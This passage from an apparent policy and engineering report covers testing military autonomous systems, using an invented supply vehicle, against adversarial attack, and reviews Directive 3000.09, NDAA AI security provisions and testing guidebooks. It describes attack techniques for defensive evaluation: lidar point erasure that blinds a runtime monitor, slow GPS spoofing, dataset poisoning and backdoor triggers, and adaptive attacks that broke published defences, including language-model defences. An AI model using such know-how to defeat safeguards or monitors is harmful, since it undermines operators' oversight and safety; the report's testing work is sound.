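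Testers can measure trust by how often operators accept the machine's output when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Both rates are needed because an operator who accepts everything, including every error, scores perfectly on the first. The damage from an attack may persist after the attack ends, so testers should measure both rates before, during and after it. They should also run long sessions in which most hours are uneventful, because operators who expect an attack in every trial will be more alert than a tired crew in the third week of a deployment. Student volunteers in a laboratory are an even poorer substitute for that crew.

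## Resilience requirements and protective design

A contract clause reading "the vehicle shall be robust to attack" is nearly useless to a tester. Every vehicle withstands some attacks and fails under others, so the contractor can always argue that the attack in a failed trial didn't count. The Department of Defense admits that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often subjective, incomplete or untestable. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI, defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", but doesn't specify the level or the circumstances.

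### A requirement that a vehicle can fail

Officials have to settle five things in advance to make a resilience requirement enforceable. The table shows all five for an unarmed supply vehicle on a 20-kilometre route. The vehicle and all the numbers are invented.

| Part of the requirement | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Four people with $50,000 of commercial equipment, six weeks to prepare and a captured copy of the vehicle's models. They can place objects on the road, jam or spoof satellite navigation, and spoof the lidar. They cannot reach the supplier's computers. |
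| Function to preserve | Deliver the cargo, which normally takes 33 minutes at 10 metres per second. |
| Tolerated loss | At least 90 percent of attacked deliveries arrive no more than 60 minutes late. Fewer than one in 1,000 involves a collision with a person. |
| Safe fallback | If the vehicle cannot confirm its position or the road ahead, it stops within 25 metres and calls an operator. After ten minutes without an answer, it goes back the way it came. |
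| Evidence owed | 22 attacked deliveries in a row without a failure. Government testers also get the models, the training records and the vehicle's logs. |

The description of the attacker matters most because it determines which attacks the requirement covers. The four attackers are assumed to have the vehicle's models because an enemy may capture a vehicle, and because hiding the model gave little protection in the RAND experiment. The requirement doesn't cover poisoned training data because these attackers can't reach the supplier. Poisoning needs a separate requirement, with provenance records or an AI bill of materials as part of the evidence.

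The test requires 22 successful deliveries in a row because a vehicle that completes 90 percent of its deliveries under attack has only about a 10 percent chance (0.9²²) of passing. A worse vehicle would pass even less often, so a pass gives the government 90 percent confidence that the true completion rate is at least 90 percent. Contractors could reasonably object that a good vehicle will often fail, since one that completes 95 percent of deliveries has only a 32 percent chance of passing. Allowing one failure in 38 deliveries gives the government the same confidence and raises that vehicle's chance of passing to 43 percent.

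The limit on collisions is far harder to demonstrate. By the same calculation, testers would need 2,302 deliveries under attack without a collision, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation and analysis of the braking system. All of these figures also depend on the attacks the test team chose, and a more inventive team with the same budget might stop the vehicle more often.

The limit on lateness is meant to prevent excessive caution. A vehicle that halts whenever anything looks odd will rarely hit anyone, but an enemy could keep it stopped with a few cardboard boxes. Time spent in the fallback counts towards the 60 minutes, so a vehicle that stops too readily also fails.

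Contracts also have to secure access for testers. *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), reports that suppliers' proprietary concerns had already turned several systems into black boxes for testers. It also gives a reason not to let programmes decide for themselves whether a guideline applies to them. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to identify themselves if they involved AI, none replied, although the centre's own count was several hundred.

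Porter and colleagues recommend moving away from fixed requirements like the one in the table, because adversaries keep looking for new weaknesses and a vehicle that passed in spring may be easy to defeat by autumn. They want testers to measure how quickly an adversary can develop an exploit and how quickly the developers can counter it.

Suppose a red team needs 30 days to find a new exploit after each repair, and the developers then need 45 days to field the next repair. The fleet is exposed for 45 days out of every 75, or 60 percent of the time. Cutting the repair time to 10 days lowers this to 25 percent. A maximum repair time would therefore be a useful addition to the requirement. But it can't replace the part that covers deliveries under attack, because a quick repair doesn't help a convoy that the enemy has already stopped.

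### The missing acquisition guidelines

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon's acquisition office to establish and enforce resilience guidelines. The office does not appear to have published any, though it may have issued something restricted. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. Courtney, writing in April 2026, cites that finding and treats the gap as still open.

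Public documents from other offices now cover parts of the subject. The most important is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the policy office wrote. The acquisition office's two duties under the directive are to review certain autonomous weapons before fielding and to make sure that programmes document why a weapon is exempt from that review. The directive does not require the office to write resilience guidelines.

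### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive binds the whole department and requires testing and other measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons will function "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes tactics in response to a defence, so a test that only replayed a fixed list of known attacks would arguably not meet this standard. The military services must also design the AI in these weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

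*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* defines failure broadly, with causes that include jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattack and supply chain infiltration. The definition also deals with excessive caution, since minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This report cites the unofficial full-text copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies.

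Autonomous weapons outside certain exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. If the enemy's tactics change but the weapon does not, the service only has to monitor whether the weapon needs more testing.

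Before approving a weapon for fielding, the officials must also verify that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement resembles the speed measure Porter and colleagues proposed, but the directive does not specify a number of days.

The directive has three weaknesses as a resilience guideline. First, words such as "sufficient" and "realistic" let each programme choose which attacker to test against. Second, responsibility for testable requirements is divided awkwardly. The research office oversees them for a weapon's non-AI elements. For AI, that office and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer work on testable requirements for the Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy. Those requirements cover resistance to attack only indirectly, through an ethical principle that includes security. Third,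 the directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the supply vehicle.

A new version of the directive is overdue. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which dates the order to 5 June 2026. That made the update due by 3 September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post article summarised in Russian in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, and none seems to have followed by early December. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force.

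The update may not strengthen the wording on testing. According to the same article, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements for "predictable" and "reliable" operation from draft UN rules on such weapons. Congress could write some standards into law so that the Pentagon could not change them alone. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a first step toward this.

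### AI security rules and catalogues of attacks

Congress has already legislated on the security of military AI, including unarmed systems. Courtney summarises three sections of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed on 18 December 2025:

- Section 1512 gives the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI.
- Section 1513 requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, built on the rules that defence contractors already follow.
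- Section 1533 sets up a team, due by June 2026, to develop standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models.

A separate provision, recorded in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, concerns notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09.

The threats that Courtney lists under Section 1512 include model tampering, extraction, prompt injection and supply chain attacks, but not adversarial patches or spoofed sensors. A policy that covered only the listed threats would protect the computers used to build a vehicle's models much better than it would protect the vehicle on a road.

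NSPM-11 comes closer to the test guidance that the Defense Science Board wanted. It required the Pentagon (acting through the National Security Agency's director) and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI, including during sustainment, within 120 days. A second order called for baseline AI security practices. But these officials send their drafts to the White House for review, and the test methods may be classified, so outsiders may never learn how demanding the methods are.

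The Pentagon's security guidance for AI has become firmer. Its chief information security officer, David McKeown, told Federal News Network that an earlier set of AI controls was "a little bit more vague" than usual, "but it's a start". The current *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) helps programmes adapt the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity process to AI.

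The guide itself is advisory, but a newer instruction makes part of it compulsory. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains that teams developing proprietary software may now use only AI tools that were built to the guide's requirements and that the department has formally authorised. This covers an AI assistant that helps write the vehicle's braking code, but not the vision model that decides when to brake.

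Two public catalogues can help officials describe the attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage at which they occur. MITRE, a non-profit research company, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack tactics and techniques with case studies. An official could use either to check that a requirement hasn't left out a class of attack, but neither specifies how well a system must perform to pass a test.

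Britain has something closer to a general rule. The first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is a Ministry of Defence directive to its own staff that covers AI throughout defence, armed or not. It mostly assigns responsibilities and processes, so a British project team would still have to choose which attacker to test against and what limits to set.

| Document | Version | Binding force | Covers an unarmed supply vehicle? |
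|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023, update overdue | Binds the Pentagon | No |
| Defence authorisation act, AI security sections | December 2025 | Law; binds the Pentagon | Yes, through the policies it orders |
| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | Binds agencies, but outsiders cannot enforce it in court | Yes |
| AI cybersecurity guide | Version 2, July 2025 | Advisory; partly compulsory since 8 September 2026 | Yes, for cybersecurity |
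| NIST taxonomy | 2025 edition | Voluntary | As a reference |
| MITRE ATLAS | Continually updated | Voluntary | As a reference |
| JSP 936, Part 1 | November 2024 | Binds the UK Ministry of Defence | British vehicles only |

An American programme office buying the supply vehicle would thus have to write the attacker, the limits and the fallback into the contract itself.

### Runtime assurance

The contractor then has to build a vehicle that can meet the requirement. Since it is hard to make a learned model itself robust, designers often try to limit the damage a wrong output can do. In runtime assurance, a monitor hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when the main one approaches a limit. The F-16 fighter has a system of this type. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

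On the supply vehicle, it could work like this:

1. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and calculates how far the vehicle needs to stop. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is vt + v²/2a. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that is 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres.
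2. The switching rule adds a margin of 5 metres. When an obstacle is within 22.5 metres, the monitor takes control away from the main planner.
3. The backup controller brakes in a straight line. It has no learned components, so engineers can check it much more thoroughly than the planner.
4. The main planner regains control once the road has been clear for 35 metres for three seconds. The gap between 22.5 and 35 metres keeps control from flickering back and forth. If the road stays blocked, the vehicle calls an operator.

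Testers can show that the vehicle will stop in time by examining only the monitor, the switching rule, the backup controller and the brakes, without having to understand the learned planner.

This reasoning fails if the distance is wrong. Researchers have hidden real cars from a lidar by erasing most of the points it would have recorded. Suppose an attacker does this to a barrier 20 metres ahead. If the monitor uses the same lidar as the planner, it will calculate that the road is clear for 80 metres. The planner will drive on, the backup controller will never start, and the vehicle will hit the barrier even though all the software worked correctly.

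Giving the monitor its own radar would defeat this attack, but the designers would then have to decide what happens when the radar and lidar readings conflict.

| Rule for braking | Sensors to fool to hide an obstacle | Sensors to fool to create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either of two sensors detects an obstacle | 2 | 1 |
| Brake only if both of two sensors detect it | 1 | 2 |
| Brake if at least two of three sensors detect it | 2 | 2 |

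With two sensors, any rule the designers choose leaves the attacker one easy option. A third sensor removes that option but adds cost, weight and power consumption, and it helps only if the sensors fail independently. The 2024 experiment showed that an attacker can sometimes use a single object to fool a camera, a lidar and a radar together.

Slow attacks are even harder to catch. If a spoofer makes the vehicle's satellite position drift sideways by 10 centimetres every second, the vehicle steers to cancel the apparent drift and leaves its lane, while the monitor shows it exactly on course. After 40 seconds it is 4 metres off. Wheel and inertial sensors offer an independent check, but their errors grow with distance. An error of 1 percent of the distance travelled would also reach 4 metres after 40 seconds at 10 metres per second, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch this attack would also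 go off on ordinary trips. The vehicle needs an occasional position fix from another source, such as a surveyed landmark.

Runtime assurance also protects only what engineers can express as a measurable limit. A vehicle that follows a false sign onto an enemy-controlled road may keep a safe distance from every obstacle and still be captured. Designers could limit departures from the planned route, but then the vehicle would need help to get around a real roadblock.

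Testers should also examine the backup controller. Stopping is sensible on a quiet road but dangerous under artillery fire, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop at all. An enemy may also trigger the switching rule on purpose, as with the simulated fighter's altitude limit, so testers should measure how long an attacking team that knows the rule can keep the vehicle in fallback.

### Code isolation and graceful degradation

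A monitor is of little use if an attacker who has compromised the vision software can also switch the monitor off. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends code isolation, which separates critical software from the rest. On the supply vehicle, the monitor and the brake controller could run on their own processor and accept only a few types of message from the vision computer. Malicious code hidden in a downloaded model file would then have no direct route to the brakes.

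Isolation can also reduce testing. When developers retrain the vision model, the braking software stays the same, so testers can concentrate on the new model and its effects. However, isolation requires a second processor and extra wiring, and it adds some delay in passing messages. It also doesn't check whether a message is true, so if the vision model has been fooled, a false "road clear" message will still pass through as valid.

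Graceful degradation means giving up part of a system's performance to keep its most important function. If the supply vehicle loses its lidar, for example, it could slow from 10 to 3 metres per second. Its stopping distance then falls from 17.5 to about 2.6 metres, so a camera with a much shorter useful range is enough.

At the lower speed, each kilometre takes almost four minutes longer. The vehicle can cover about 15 of its 20 kilometres this way before it exceeds the 60-minute delay the requirement allows, and if it covers the whole route slowly, it arrives 78 minutes late. Designers who do this calculation early will know whether they need a faster degraded mode. Testers will know that a brief attack isn't enough, because the vehicle might withstand ten minutes of jamming but fail under ninety.

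Slowing down also leaves the vehicle on the road for up to 111 minutes instead of 33. An enemy with a mortar might jam the sensors just to get a slower target. A test that scores degraded driving as a success should also record the extra exposure.

Each added mode also has to be tested. A vehicle with four modes has 12 possible transitions from one mode to another, and a fifth mode raises this to 20. For weapons, the text of Directive 3000.09 in AGORA provides for additional testing of each new or revised operating state, as the operational test office directs, and states that changes to the transitions may require another operational test of the whole system. A vehicle is probably safer with a few well-tested modes than with many that nobody has had time to test.

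### Assurance cases

The argument that the vehicle is resilient now has many parts: brake trials, an analysis of the monitor, deliveries under attack, security scans, and assumptions about which sensors can fail together. An assurance case organizes them. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, define an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular claim is true.

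For the supply vehicle, the main claim might be that it will complete its deliveries against the assumed attacker without exceeding the tolerated loss. One supporting claim is that it will stop before an obstacle even if the enemy fools one of its sensors. Evidence could include stopping distances from brake trials and the results of separate attacks on the lidar and the radar. The supporting claim also depends on no single attack fooling both sensors.

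Writing down the assumption that the lidar and radar fail independently lets a reviewer challenge it. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of fooling each sensor and the chances are independent, the attacker will fool both 1 percent of the time. But both sensors may take their clock signal from the satellite navigation receiver, and a spoofer who disrupts that signal might disable them together. The chance of a double failure could then be as high as 10 percent, and testing each sensor alone would not reveal this.

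Kapusta and colleagues think assurance cases can also close gaps between specialist reviews. In their example, security testers look for familiar software flaws and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical reliability. Neither group examines whether an adversarial patch could make the robot move dangerously, so the robot passes both reviews. An assurance case would require someone to make a claim about that danger and find evidence for it, but only if someone had thought of the danger.

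The case also has to stay current. In their framework, a programme prepares an assurance plan, establishes the case, and then maintains it for as long as the system is in use. Maintenance may be the hardest part. Courtney describes a January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of War that calls for new AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If a robot's language-model planner changed every month, any claim that depends on the planner would need new evidence every month.

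The services have no common standard for how much evidence is enough. According to Courtney, each service's test authority sets its own thresholds, including sample sizes and the attacks a system must face. If the Air Force certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy would not have to read its assurance case before adapting the model for ship turbines. Courtney acknowledges that different uses need different evidence, but one service could accept 22 attacked deliveries from a contractor while another demanded 200 for the same level of risk.

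Critics object that assurance cases can become paperwork, and cite the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had been prepared badly, largely because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. They had treated the case as a document to complete and missed the dangers it was supposed to uncover.

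The Pentagon framework is open to the same problem. It treats a system as assured once the relevant people have sufficient confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it, so "assured" describes their judgement rather than the system. It also lets programmes rearrange existing safety and security documents into an assurance case to avoid repeating tests. That will save time where the old tests were relevant, but if none of them included an adversarial patch, the rearranged documents will contain no evidence of how the system responds to one. Kapusta and colleagues ask for extra assessments of adversarial attacks where needed, but someone still has to judge where they are needed.

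The objection is strongest when the contractor writes the case, chooses the evidence and knows that the reviewers want to approve it. A programme office can reduce the risk by paying a separate team to look for false assumptions and requiring the case to include failed tests as well as successful ones. It can also give each piece of evidence an expiry condition, such as a change of model, sensor or enemy tactic. A reviewer could then reject the supply vehicle's case simply because its lidar trials predate the current lidar.

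## Developmental testing

Most of the evidence in an assurance case for a new system comes from developmental testing. Contractors and government teams usually test the dataset and trained model first, then the whole system in simulation, then the real computer and sensors on a bench, and finally a vehicle outdoors. A computer can run a model on a million attacked images overnight, while a field team may carry out only a few attacks a day. It therefore makes sense to search for weaknesses in the early stages and use the later ones to check which are real.

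| Stage | Attacks to try | What to measure | What may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Planted poison, wrong labels | Share of planted records that the checks find | Clean data doesn't prevent evasion, or a backdoor in a pretrained model |
| Model | Digital evasion, backdoor triggers, extraction | Accuracy under attack, queries needed to copy the model | A digital change may not survive printing, distance or the vehicle's memory |
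| Simulated system | Decoys, hostile vehicles, compromised teammates | Missions completed, collisions | Simulated sensors differ from real ones |
| Hardware in the loop | Spoofed signals, malformed messages, tampered updates | Time to detect the attack and to reach a safe state | Signals sent by cable bypass the antenna and the weather |
| Field | Printed patches, live jamming, staged roadblocks | Deliveries completed under attack | Few runs, at one site, against one team of attackers |

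### From ad hoc testing to two guidebooks

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that the US Air Force requested, found that the Air Force's testing of AI was largely ad hoc, with no standard, repeatable process. In *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the study, one speaker admits, "We are not classically trained to do this". At the time, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had not yet published formal guidance on AI.

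The committee thought that most published attacks needed unimpeded access to the model and so were unlikely to be practical against a protected Air Force system. That was reasonable for an aircraft on a closed network, but it is less reassuring for a drone that an enemy can capture. The umbrellas that fooled commercial drones also worked without any access to the model. The committee's other main finding, that defences designed to stop known attacks are not effective against novel ones, has held up better. The committee recommended a standing red-team activity and a senior official with authority over AI testing across the Air Force.

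The gap in formal guidance has since narrowed. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued an instruction and a manual in December 2024, and the developmental test office followed with its two guidebooks in 2025. In August 2025, the Air Force Test Pilot School held a two-week AI workshop for its students and for MQ-9, B-52 and F-35 crews and technicians (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025, *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator*).

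The Air Force also told MeriTalk that it wanted a new AI Center of Excellence to be fully capable by mid-2026. Its chief data and AI officer told FedTech (2025) that a manual on AI risk management was due in early 2026. Neither plan commits the Air Force to test its own models by attacking them before fielding them.

The two guidebooks are advisory, so a programme manager can ignore either without breaking a rule. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explained in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that instructions and manuals set the Pentagon's requirements and guidebooks add detail.

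### Checking the dataset

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems has testers help verify that data are correctly labelled, relevant to the mission and free from poisoning. It suggests they review data cards, which record where a dataset came from and how developers processed it. They can also use exploratory data analysis, such as histograms and box plots, to look for outliers and gaps. When the guidebook came out, there was no official guidance on how to comply with the department's rule on accrediting such data.

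A red team can measure how well these checks work by planting poison in a copy of the dataset. If it hides 200 poisoned images among 100,000 and inspectors look at a random 1,000, the chance that their sample contains at least one poisoned image is 87 percent. If the red team hides only 20, the chance falls to 18 percent. Inspectors may also fail to recognise a poisoned image when they see one. In a clean-label attack, they would see what looks like an ordinary picture of a dog, labelled "dog", and a histogram wouldn't reveal the poison either. These methods therefore can't support a claim that a dataset is "free from poisoning". Testers should report which kinds of poison they planted and what share the checks found.

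Testers also need their own test data. The guidebook recommends that they help divide the data, and warns against a test set that is too similar to the training set. One measure of similarity, still a research topic, counts combinations of conditions. For example, the training images might include lorries in snow and lorries at night, but no lorry in snow at night. If the test set also lacks that combination, a good score is no evidence that the system will work on a snowy night, when an enemy might choose to attack.

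### Three ways to score an attack

Once a model is trained, testers can attack it directly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under attack. Attack success rate usually means the share of inputs the model got right before the attack and gets wrong after it. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted.

These definitions can produce three different figures from one experiment. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 road images correctly, and an attack reduces this to 630. Robust accuracy is 63 percent. The attack succeeded on 270 of the original 900, a success rate of 30 percent. If the attacker wanted the answer "clear road" and got it on 90 of the 900, the targeted success rate is 10 percent. A contractor who quotes the 10 percent and a critic who quotes the 63 percent could both be correct.

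Averages across attacks are also misleading. A model might classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly when it is not under attack. If one attack causes errors on 200 of those 900 and a second causes errors on a different 200, robust accuracy against either one alone is 70 percent. But an enemy can use whichever attack works on a given scene, and the model withstands both on only 500 images, so its robust accuracy against the pair is 50 percent. Testers should therefore score each image by its worst result across all the attacks.

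Neither measure shows whether the supply vehicle delivers its cargo. Testers also need mission-level measures, such as the share of deliveries that arrive on time with and without an attack, the number of collisions, and how long the vehicle takes to recover. The Department of Defense separates model robustness from system robustness for this reason. A weak camera model may do little harm if radar detects what the camera misses, but a model with 95 percent robust accuracy could be dangerous if the 5 percent it gets wrong are all barriers that it classifies as clear road.

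The February guidebook gives an example of how a model score can work against the mission. If a contractor earns its incentive payment for detecting chemical attacks, it will train a detector that rarely misses one but often raises false alarms. A detector that samples the air once a minute and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of samples would raise about 14 false alarms a day, and soldiers would soon stop putting on their masks.

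The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends accuracy, precision, recall, F1-score and latency as metrics for testing AI models. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real, recall is the share of real objects that it detects, and the F1-score combines the two. The guidebook also recommends including adversarial attacks among the test cases, but none of the metrics it lists is designed for them. Testers can calculate any of the five for a model under attack, but they would have to decide for themselves which inputs to count and how to combine results from several attacks.

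All of this assumes that the testers can query the model. If they cannot, they can only attack the complete vehicle and watch what it does.

### Attacks designed against the defence

A test with a standard attack measures resistance only to that attack. The same defence can be much less effective against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker studies the defence first and designs the attack to get around it.

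In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. Seven worked mainly by hiding the gradient, the information an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

One of the broken defences randomly resized and padded every image before classifying it. A gradient calculated once is right for one random size but wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random sizes, and the resulting perturbation reduced the model's accuracy to zero. Other defences rounded the pixel values, which made the gradient zero almost everywhere and gave the standard attack no direction to follow. The researchers calculated the gradient using a smooth approximation of the rounding step, then used that gradient to attack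 the real model.

Developers learned from this, but not enough. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though most of the developers had tried to test against adaptive attacks. The pattern has continued with language models. In an October 2025 paper, adaptive attacks got past 12 defences, with success rates above 90 percent for most of them. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Guidehouse, a consultancy, cites the 90 percent figure without limiting it to most of the defences.

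A tester without the time to invent a new attack can still look for signs that a test was too weak:

- A slow attack that takes many small steps does worse than a fast one that takes a single step.
- An attacker with full knowledge of the model does worse than one without it.
- The model still gets some images right when the attacker may change every pixel as much as they like. With that freedom, the attacker could turn any image plain grey, so the attack must be failing for some other reason.
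- Random changes fool the model where the attack found nothing.

Any of these suggests that the attack is broken, not that the defence is good.

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), launched in 2019, produced public tools for this work. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM started, is a library of attacks and defences that covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and the recovery of training data. Armory runs attacks against a model under recorded settings, so that another team can repeat the experiment. APRICOT is a set of about 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real places, which lets testers check a detector without printing their own patches.

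Attack libraries save a programme office months of programming and let it compare contractors on equal terms. But a library contains published attacks, and a contractor can train against every one of them. An expert still has to study the defence and adapt the attack to it. A contract should therefore pay for a set amount of expert time, and the report should show how the attack success rate grew with effort. If the rate was still rising when that time ran out, the final figure is too low.

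### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose the supply vehicle completes 300 simulated deliveries in randomly chosen conditions without a failure. By the same calculation as for the 22 attacked deliveries, a vehicle that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 4.9 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of doing this, so testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, n runs without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

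The calculation is correct, but it applies only to conditions that occur as often as they did in the test. The overall failure rate is an average:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here f is the chance of failure in a particular condition and w is how often that condition occurs. If there are 1,000 equally common conditions and the vehicle always fails in one of them, when a low sun is behind a wet reflective board, and never in the others, its failure rate is 0.1 percent. The claim of "below 1 percent" would be true, and the vehicle would have a 74 percent chance of completing 300 random runs without a failure. An enemy who discovers the weakness will wait for a low sun and put out a wet board. This changes w for that condition from 0.001 to 1, and the vehicle fails every time.

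After 30,000 random runs without a failure, testers could claim a failure rate below 0.01 percent. An attacker could still stop every convoy by deliberately creating a condition rarer than that. Testers should therefore report the results of random runs separately from the results under attack.

### Experimental design and search

Pentagon regulations require statistical methods in testing, and the main one is design of experiments. Testers list the factors that matter, such as light, speed and terrain, and choose combinations that give the most information for the fewest runs. Twelve factors with ten settings each have a trillion combinations, but 121 well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings from any two factors.

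The 121 runs can include at most 121 of the 1,000 possible combinations of settings for any three factors. The design will therefore probably miss a failure that occurs only when a low sun, a wet board and a left-hand bend are combined. Because a learned model can behave quite differently between two test points, the Department of Defense warns that these methods overestimate how predictable a system is and fail to find its worst behaviour. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods.

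It suggests searching for the worst case, using each result to choose the next test. Suppose 20 factors each have two settings, which gives about a million combinations, and the vehicle hits a barrier in only one of them. Three hundred random runs have a 0.03 percent chance of finding that combination. If each harmful setting also makes the vehicle stop a little closer to the barrier, a tester can find it in 22 runs by running the normal case, changing the factors one at a time, and then combining all the harmful settings.

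The search works only because near misses guide it toward failures. If the vehicle stops a comfortable 5 metres short in every combination except one, and fails without warning in that one, a search is no better than guessing. Many planted backdoors behave this way because a partial trigger has almost no effect. Search is therefore a good way to find weaknesses in braking or planning, but testers need other methods to find hidden triggers.

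Testers also need to recognise a failure, which is hard when nobody knows the right answer. Metamorphic testing checks whether the output changes as it should when testers alter the input. If they mirror a map of a minefield, for example, the planned route should be mirrored too, even if nobody knows the best route. If a system detects a lorry in an image but not in a slightly darker copy, one of the two results is wrong, and testers can tell this without knowing whether the image contains a lorry.

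### Whether the simulation is right

Searches need thousands of runs, so they nearly always take place in simulation. The automated tools mentioned in the February guidebook all depend on the programme already having an accredited simulator, one that officials have approved for that particular use. Yet the guidebook also notes that simulations were not yet ready for mission-informed testing of AI. A programme may therefore have good search software but no trustworthy simulator to run it on.

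The most faithful simulation runs the vehicle's actual software on simulated sensor data. This can be slow, because some autonomy software works properly only in real time. Testing the collision limit in the earlier example requires 2,302 deliveries of 33 minutes each, which would take one computer 53 days, or 100 computers about 13 hours.

To validate a simulator, testers run the same trials in simulation and in the field and compare the results. Good agreement on ordinary roads is encouraging, but the Department of Defense acknowledges that its validation methods don't work for conditions where there is no live data and behaviour may change abruptly. Attacks fall into this category. A simulator might predict stopping distances to within a few centimetres and still get the glare on a printed patch completely wrong.

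Simulated testing can miss real weaknesses and produce false ones. A simulator that leaves out lens flare will miss attacks that rely on it. A search for attacks may also exploit a fault in the simulator, such as a wall that becomes invisible from one angle, and report a weakness that the real vehicle doesn't have. The Department of Defense recommends alternating between large numbers of simulated tests and small numbers of realistic ones. Testers should reproduce the most damaging simulated attacks in the field. They should also try a few attacks that failed in simulation, to find weaknesses the simulator misses.

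### Hardware in the loop and the field

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the vehicle's real computer and some of its real sensors receive artificial signals on a bench. Testers can feed a false position into the satellite navigation receiver by cable, send malformed messages to the brake controller, or install a tampered model file. They can't easily broadcast false navigation signals outdoors, because a transmitter strong enough to fool the vehicle may also fool aircraft and civilian drivers.

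The bench is the best place to measure how quickly the system reacts, because a simulation that ignores processing time would miss delays on the real computer. Suppose the spoofing alarm takes half a second in simulation but two seconds on the real computer, which is busy with camera images. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle would travel an extra 15 metres before reacting, three times the 5-metre safety margin in the braking rule. An attacker might even cause the delay by filling the scene with objects for the vision software to classify.

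But a signal sent by cable doesn't pass through the antenna. The antenna may reject signals from low angles, which would make spoofing harder, or the vehicle's metal body may reflect them, which could make it easier. Bench tests also don't expose the system to vibration, mud or overheating.

Field testing usually starts on a cheaper substitute for the real vehicle. The Department of Defense describes a progression for aircraft software from simulated physics to small drones, then to the X-62A, a modified F-16, and finally to the operational aircraft. This is a sensible way to avoid crashing expensive prototypes, but attack results may not transfer well between platforms. A camera mounted half a metre higher sees a printed patch from a different angle, and a faster aircraft sees it for less time. If a patch fails against the substitute, testers should try it again on the final vehicle.

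Testers can also use live, virtual and constructive testing, in which a real vehicle drives on a range while its software receives simulated enemies, some controlled by people and others by a program. They can then test the vehicle against 50 hostile drones without buying any. But if the simulated drones enter the software after the perception stage, the test doesn't show whether the vehicle's sensors would have detected them.

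### Formal verification

In formal verification, engineers state a property precisely and prove mathematically that it holds in every case, instead of testing a sample of cases. For the supply vehicle's monitor, the property might be that the main planner never has control when the measured distance to an obstacle is less than 22.5 metres. The monitor has only a few modes and rules, so a program called a model checker can check every combination of them. If a combination violates the property, the program produces the exact sequence of events that leads to it.

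The September guidebook refers testers to HACMS, a DARPA programme that used formal methods to build secure software for drones and other vehicles. On an unmanned helicopter, a red team that already controlled one part of the software could not break out of it to reach the flight controls.

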